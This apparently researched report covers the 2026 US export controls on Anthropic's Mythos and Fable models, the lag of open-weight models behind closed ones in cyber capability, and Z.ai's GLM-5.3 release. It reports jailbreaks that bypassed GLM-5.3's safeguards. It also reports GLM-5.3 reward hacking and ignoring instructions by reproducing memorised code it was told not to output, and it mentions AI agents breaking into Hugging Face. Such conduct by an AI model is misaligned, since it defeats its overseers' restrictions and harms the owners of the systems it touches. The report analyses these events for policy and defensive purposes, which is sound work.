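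Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published its weights on 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release the market's reply to the order and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may well have chosen the date for effect, but it must have trained the model before the order. Interconnects noted at the time, in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, that nobody yet knew how the model's cyber skill compared with that of its predecessors. The release therefore showed only that the order had not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong models. In later tests, GLM-5.2 performed close to Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos.

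If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have used it to do what the report described throughout the shutdown. The order could have denied such a service only Mythos's more advanced skills, and neither side published evidence that the jailbreak gave access to those.

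### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with cyber safeguards, stayed offline. The decision to restore the version without them first suggests that the government had more confidence in vetting users than in filtering their requests.

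On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Lutnick withdrew it completely. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and he also confirmed the change publicly (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

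The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic listed these commitments itself:

- Government testers get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
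- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier raised more false alarms during routine programming, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and would have to work with the stricter filters. She added that attackers could still use open-weight and foreign models.

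The episode also affected OpenAI, although it received no such order. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, the president had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release, but the order gave companies good reason to hesitate before refusing a voluntary request.

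### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, yet the order covered all foreign nationals except lawful permanent residents of the United States. He also relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

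Even if the models were a technology that the department could control, it is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. When a programmer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer reaches France. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

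The weights are the clearest case, because anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

The models' answers might count as exports if they contain information necessary to develop or use something already under export control. For example, a detailed guide to building controlled equipment for cyberattacks could qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items those answers would help develop or use.

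Under US rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Such a "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A person who rents time on a remote computer does not receive the computer's design.

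The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's skill, giving access resembles slowly handing over the technology. But Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Given that exclusion, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring model access under the rule.

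In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology from abroad. Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use, though he thought the government had at least a plausible case. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

### Why the order could not reach published weights

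The law is clearer for open-weight models. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it, with some exceptions. Weights that anyone may download and share fit this description. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that Fable 5 was also public because anyone could subscribe to it, but subscribers could not download the model or share it.

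An earlier rule treated open-weight models the same way. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the controls covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, including some that companies abroad had trained on chips made with US technology.

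The rule also applied the idea of marginal risk by exempting any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so the exemption did not apply to Fable 5. It probably would not have helped anyway, because no open-weight model was known to match Mythos in June 2026.

An export order could stop the spread of an open-weight model only if it came before publication and the developer had to obey US law. The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off the service. Z.ai published the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from China, so no American exporter had to apply for a licence, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards. The US government might forbid American companies to host or use such a model, but this would restrict American defenders while attackers abroad kept their copies.

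## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Restricting a closed model protects software only until an open-weight model becomes as skilled. Researchers measure this lag as the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, and in October, Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7.

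### How to calculate a lag

Testers measure the lag by giving an open-weight model a set of tasks, finding the closed model that scored about the same, and subtracting one release date from the other. For example, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's narrow tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI lists as released on 5 February, 131 days (4.3 months) earlier. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) earlier. The "4 to 7 months" therefore combines two lags for the same model, one for short tasks and one for a long attack, and is not a margin of error.

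The method's precision depends on how often closed companies release models. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a slightly lower score for GLM-5.2 could have added weeks to its estimated lag.

A tester can't calculate the lag behind a closed model until an open-weight model matches it. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview was 70 days old and still well ahead, so the lag behind it was known only to be more than 70 days. The 4.3-month figure is the time it took to catch up with a model from February.

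### AISI's July study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two open-weight models it thought might be the best at cyber tasks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2's average success rate was close to those of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

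AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. So the tighter token limit doesn't explain the lag on these tasks.

The long attack was The Last Ones, on which Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Models generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the most cyber-capable models even then. DeepSeek must therefore trail by more than seven months on this range, so the headline figure of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 rather than DeepSeek.

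AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. However, Irregular found the same weakness in its own multi-stage attack scenarios, where GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never a whole attack. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, did better, so GLM-5.2 was more than six months behind on these scenarios. The exact gap cannot be determined from these scores, because a score of zero ties GLM-5.2 with every older model that also solved nothing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the next model, GLM-5.3, completed some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's October tests.

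AISI also reported that the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. The earlier range comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September of that year, so outsiders can't check it. The two ranges overlap, and the later one is based on two models. The lag probably shrank, but these numbers don't show by how much. AISI says it is uncertain whether the lag will change in future.

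One possible reason for a short lag is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, the lag depends partly on who can use the closed models, because a company can't easily train on the answers of a model that only vetted organisations can query. Vetted access would then slow down competitors trying to match a model, as well as keeping attackers away from it for a few months.

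### What the models cost to run

AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| A 100-million-token run on a range | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
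| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

AISI actually ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have been different.

The narrow-task figures leave out the cost of failure because they cover only tasks that both models solved every time. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, each success costs ten times as much as an attempt. This hardly matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, since 44 of its attempts would still cost less than one by Opus 4.5. But repeated attempts don't help if the model can never do the task. One Opus run on The Last Ones costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but those runs might all get stuck in the same place.

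GLM-5.2's price advantage is only about twofold, which can easily disappear on harder work. In the November search for flaws in Windows, the newer GLM-5.3 cost about ten times as much per flaw found as OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Sol.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. The $85 that buys 100 million tokens from Opus 4.6 would buy about 185 million from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lag might therefore be shorter in a test with equal budgets, especially for DeepSeek. The difference may not be large, though, since raising the token limit on the narrow tasks didn't change which closed models the open-weight ones matched.

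### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI completed its own assessment on 8 July and also found GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, which gives the same lag of 4.3 months. It used different tasks from AISI's, so the agreement is worth something. It also compared GLM-5.2 with stronger closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of capability flags collected | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
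| CTF-Archive, share of challenges solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 came last on both tests, well behind two closed models that the public could already use. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the CTF-Archive challenges, and CAISI estimated that it would have solved about 32 per cent of the full set.

To turn such scores into a single measure of skill, CAISI used item response theory, a method originally developed for human exams. Each model has a skill level θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

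p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's skill equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50 per cent chance of solving the task. CAISI estimated the skill levels and difficulties that best fit all its results, including some from two older cyber benchmarks. On the scale it published, an extra 400 points of skill multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of solving a task to about 91 per cent.

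The formula assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. CAISI's scores don't quite fit this assumption. Mythos Preview was 16.5 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but 4.9 points behind it on CTF-Archive, and no single skill level for each model can reproduce both results. Similarly, GLM-5.2 was strong on short tasks and weak on long attacks. The 4.3-month lag is therefore an average over the tasks CAISI happened to include.

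The lag may also look shorter than it is because both of CAISI's main cyber tests are public, so a developer can prepare a model for them. CAISI did not report that Z.ai had done this. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test, even though Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 at coding.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, which covered activities such as sabotage and evading common defences. Publicly known jailbreaks made little difference, and the best of them tended to make the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the exploit-development tasks, which all came from ExploitBench.

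These results are consistent with each other, because building an exploit looks much the same whether the person asking is an attacker or a defender. A model that refuses only when the purpose sounds malicious will help with most of the technical work.

SaferAI, a non-profit, found an even larger difference in refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like CAISI's exploit-development tasks than CAISI's openly malicious requests, which would explain why GLM-5.2 refused some of those requests but none of SaferAI's tasks.

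SaferAI also considered GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It can't have based this only on its cyber test, because the test can't measure the skill of a model that won't attempt the tasks. CAISI avoided this problem by testing the closed models with their system-level safeguards off.

A lag measured that way doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who wants an exploit and can't get past Opus 4.7's safeguards may get more help from GLM-5.2, even if it is the less skilled model. As SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The frontier of capability here means the most capable models available at a given time.

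Vetted defenders can use closed models with fewer restrictions, so the relevant lag for them is the one measured with safeguards off. That lag is roughly how long they have a better model than any available for download.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

The estimate of 6 to 7 months comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and concerns GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index, the combination of benchmarks with which it had compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in June. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the main scores:

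| Model | Type | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch AI's estimate looks longer than AISI's mainly because the two count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart wrote on 23 October that GLM-5.3 was roughly where the best closed models had been "about six to seven months ago". They seem to be counting back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. AISI counts from the open-weight model's release. If Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, GLM-5.3 came out 5.8 months after GPT-5.4, which it beat, and 4.2 months after GPT-5.5, which it didn't quite match. By AISI's method, the lag is then about 4 to 6 months,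 close to AISI's figure for GLM-5.2.

Both measures are useful. AISI's method measures how long open-weight developers took to catch up, which a company needs to know to estimate how much of a head start vetted access will give defenders. Epoch AI's figure measures how long ago closed models first matched the best model anyone can download today. It grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

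The lag also depends on which open-weight model is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated lags in general ability, not cyber skill. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, while Amazon's Ergo, released that week, was 177 days behind. A newer open-weight model can therefore be further behind than an older one, and a lag given for "open-weight models" normally describes only the best of them.

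It is unclear whether open-weight models trail closed ones by more in cyber skill than in other areas. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026, shorter than its figure for cyber skill. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and that its cyber skill matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

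Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores on the index come from only a few tests. Epoch AI took several of the benchmark results from OpenAI's reports on its own models, so open-weight models probably have no scores on those benchmarks. The index also includes AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, so it isn't fully independent of AISI's estimate.

### How test conditions change the lag

AISI did not tune its set-up to maximise the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) suggests what more work on the set-up can achieve. Tencent ran GLM-5.2 in Atuin, a harness that divides the work among several specialised agents, and the model reproduced 1,278 of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws (84.8 per cent) on the first attempt. OpenAI had reported 81.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5.

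On those numbers, GLM-5.2 had overtaken a model less than two months older. The older GLM-5.1 scored 84.0 per cent in Atuin, and Z.ai released it 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so its lag would be negative. That is not a sensible conclusion about the models, because GPT-5.5 would probably score higher in Atuin too. The test may also be close to its ceiling, since GLM-5.2 gained less than one point over GLM-5.1. The harness can clearly change a score by enough to erase a lag of several months, so the comparison works only if both models get equally good harnesses.

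CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks to make sure that the model was running properly. The limits CAISI set on each task may still have affected the results. Models had to stop after 300 messages on each ExploitBench task and after about a million tokens on each capture-the-flag challenge, with the model's own output given the most weight in the token count. Unlike AISI, CAISI didn't report a second comparison with a larger budget. Such limits would understate the ability of a model that makes slow but steady progress.

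AISI's July ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. This made the attacks easier for every model, but not necessarily equally. If closed models are better at avoiding detection, for example, their lead would be larger on a defended network than on The Last Ones. If defences stop all the models at an early step, the lead would almost vanish.

### When the closed models jump ahead

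A lag in months is a good measure of a gap in skill only while the best models improve at a steady rate, and in spring 2026 they did not. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose from 157 (GPT-5.4, 5 March) to 165 (Mythos Preview, 7 April). If two open-weight models came out on the same day with scores of 158 and 164, they would have almost the same lag, because closed models reached both scores at about the same time. But the first would be barely better than GPT-5.4, while the second would be nearly as good as Mythos Preview.

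CAISI's results show that a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind, but Mythos Preview collected 2.7 times as many ExploitBench flags. The lag places GLM-5.2 at a point before the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only two months after it released Opus 4.6.

The July 2026 studies couldn't show how long Mythos Preview's lead would last, because open-weight models were then still catching up with closed models from before the jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend that closed models had followed until then. If open-weight models stayed five months behind that earlier trend, they would need about 12 months to reach Mythos Preview's level, until roughly April 2027. The measured lag would still be five months in July 2026 and would begin to grow only in late summer,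 once open-weight models had passed the best closed models of early March. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps.

Open-weight models then departed from the old trend. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that models with exploit-building skills comparable to Mythos Preview's had arrived, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures, and that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November,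 four to five months after Mythos 5 came out.

If the lag stays the same when closed models jump in capability, open-weight models have made a similar jump a few months later. Defenders who assume from a steady lag that freely downloadable models will improve gradually would then be unprepared.

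## GLM-5.3: an open-weight release delayed by two weeks

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights by about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that Z.ai was, as far as Wagner knew, the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

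Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from more post-training. On the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Some improvement was intended, since Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, as Axios reported. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, training meant to improve the model's search for flaws unexpectedly improved its exploit-building even more.

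GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone could already download the starting point for GLM-5.3. Other people still lacked Z.ai's further training, which was a large undertaking. The company needed more practice environments than its own developers could build, so it had AI agents build some of them.

### The two weeks of review

Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights in the last week of August. Accounts differ on who else could use the model during the two-week delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired story republished by ChinaTechNews, described a limited release to trusted partners. But *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post from the small Italian technology firm noze, treated the model as already usable through Z.ai's servers on 18 August, and the DeepLearning.AI article listed subscriptions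 from $18 a month. The public could therefore probably use GLM-5.3 as a closed model almost from the start.

Z.ai said it would use the delay to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These measures were meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching or authorised testing. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Z.ai announced the release date before it had finished the assessments, so it presumably did not expect them to stop the release.

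### What protects a downloaded copy

Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with the download, because the screening, monitoring and user verification all run on Z.ai's servers. When the company announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used it after publication.

In a second post, from September, noze explains that GLM-5.3's licence is close to the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell software freely, but adds one restriction. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. This applies to a few giant cloud providers, which are also the companies best able to undercut Z.ai's own service. It doesn't cover smaller hosting companies, and criminals would ignore it.

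Size is not much of a barrier either. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many to fit in an ordinary computer's memory. But noze notes that GLM-5.2, which is just as large, can run with about 25 gigabytes of memory at a much lower speed. By 2 September, users had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under an ordinary MIT licence, about 441,000 times. The cyber scores Z.ai announced in August are for the larger model, so they don't show how capable Flash is.

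### Z.ai's scores

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of known flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, share of capability flags collected | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in "two hours" | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in "six hours" | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's model card lists the figures in the Mythos 5 column under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5. The fallback passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had handled many of the tasks, the ExploitBench score would have been closer to the 38.1 per cent that CAISI measured for that model. The score of 78.0 per cent therefore almost certainly comes from Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards.

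Several headlines relied on GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym, a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between models of this strength. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 by about 11 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be luck even without the faulty tasks that Ding and Wu found. Tencent had also already scored 84.8 per cent with the older GLM-5.2 by using a more elaborate harness.

GLM-5.3 improved far more on exploits, collecting more than twice as many ExploitBench flags as GLM-5.2, but it remained well behind Mythos 5, with about 70 per cent as many. However, models can collect flags without exploiting the intended flaw. noze points out that in the original ExploitBench study, only 36 to 83 per cent of flags came from the intended flaw, depending on the model.

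GLM-5.3 solved 12 per cent of the 869 tasks in Z.ai's version of ExploitGym within the shorter time limit and 15 per cent within the longer one. With the extra time, GLM-5.3 produced 25 more exploits and Mythos 5 produced 66 more, so the gap between them grew.

Z.ai adjusted the "hours" in this test for each model's typical speed, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. noze takes this to mean that every model could produce the same number of tokens. The model card's wording could equally mean that each model could produce as many tokens as it typically would in the time allowed. In two hours, that is about 830,000 tokens for GLM-5.3 and 290,000 for Kimi K3, which would have given GLM-5.3 a large advantage over slower open-weight models. The comparison with the American models is also uncertain, because Z.ai does not list Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among the models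 it ran on ExploitGym, so their totals probably come from tests with different limits.

### The 2,436 reported flaws

Alongside the model, Z.ai opened a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models had helped find. By 18 August, it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai had disclosed 53 and kept the other 2,383 under embargo.

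None of these totals is a count of flaws that maintainers have confirmed. According to a summary of the launch post on news.baeke.info (2026), 2,436 flaws remained after expert review, but the experts apparently came from the Chinese security teams that worked with Z.ai. Outsiders can examine only the 53 disclosed flaws, about 2 per cent of the total. Maintainers may not have confirmed even those, because a researcher can publish details after a deadline passes without a reply.

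The severity of the flaws is also unclear. Axios and noze describe 1,097 of them as critical or high, while *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) describes what seems to be the same group as medium to high. Both labels warrant some caution, since outside reviewers upheld only 62.4 per cent of the high and critical ratings from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If Z.ai's ratings were about as reliable, roughly 680 of the 1,097 flaws would keep their rating.

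GLM-5.3 did not find all of these flaws by itself. According to the ledger, one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56 per cent, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. For this reason, noze regards the total as the output of a disclosure programme rather than of a model. Axios also attributes the flaws to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general, so older versions may have found some of them.

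Z.ai reported that the oldest flaw dated from 1981 and that the flaws had gone undiscovered for 26.6 years on average. That average is surprisingly high for a list that includes Android, first released in 2008. It may cover only some of the findings.

Anthropic's early totals were just as hard to check, but the company has since published more. By 2 November, besides the 629 known fixes, its dashboard showed 733 identifiers in public vulnerability catalogues, where anyone can look up a flaw. Some flaws have two identifiers. Z.ai's ledger was only four days old on 18 August, so a fair comparison would need a later count of its fixes.

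### What outside testers found

Tests by other organisations support Z.ai's claim of a large gain in exploit-building. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published an evaluation on 30 October which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's analysis, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

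A gap of two percentage points is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's own figures, which put Mythos 5 far ahead. Anthropic probably used the older Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues compare with GLM-5.3 in their analysis. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. So by late August, anyone could download a model nearly as good at building exploits as the one Anthropic had withheld in April, though Anthropic had a much stronger model by then.

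CAISI reached a similar conclusion on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American ones. Barry estimated a longer gap of 6 to 7 months, apparently counting back from October.

GLM-5.3 was less impressive at whole attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a way into a simulated network and carry out a series of steps that depended on one another. It completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and GLM-5.2 had completed no whole attack in Irregular's tests. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, where the scenarios were not identical. Irregular first saw progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025,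 more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. The lag on long attacks may therefore be longer than CAISI's figure of four months.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, which suggests that an attacker might not need a bypass. If Z.ai did strengthen the refusals during the two weeks, the effect was small.

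Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. But better refusals would have offered only limited protection, since people who have the weights can often train refusals away. Anthropic's underlying objection is to publishing the weights of a model this capable, and it would apply to a more cautious developer too.

### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reached its answers in a test where it had to find vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that an AI-assisted review found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version to see what changed. In some runs this gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, while in others it only supported a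 finding the model had already made.

This broke no rules, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. In separate tests, however, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by ignoring a restriction. Z.ai had studied such behaviour during training and tried to prevent it.

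Memorised code is a reason to doubt some of GLM-5.3's scores. CyberGym's flaws became public between 2017 and April 2025, and anyone can read the corrected programs, so GLM-5.3 may well have seen many of those programs in training. Z.ai blocked most internet access during its cyber tests to stop the model cheating, but the model could still use what it had memorised. A zero-day has no corrected version to remember, so tests on planted or old flaws may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would search for new ones.

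The Windows study by Kim and colleagues tested models on software with no published source code that they could have memorized. GPT-6 Sol found about nine times as many flaws as GLM-5.3, a much larger gap than any in Z.ai's own comparison with closed models.

The model's failures to follow instructions are also a practical problem for people who use it to defend their systems. A security team might tell a model to test one server and leave the others alone. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model stays within such limits before giving it wider access.

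### Z.ai and its critics

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders who have no access to Mythos. In a post Axios quoted, the company called for an "open shield" to protect an open world. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities.

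Most of this help does not require public weights. Z.ai could have run OpenVuln and given maintainers access on its own servers, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 for business customers. But some defenders need their own copy, because they may not send their code to another company or because they need a model that won't refuse to help in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the safeguards on American models hindered the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The US order in June gave foreign defenders another reason to want a copy, because Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models within hours.

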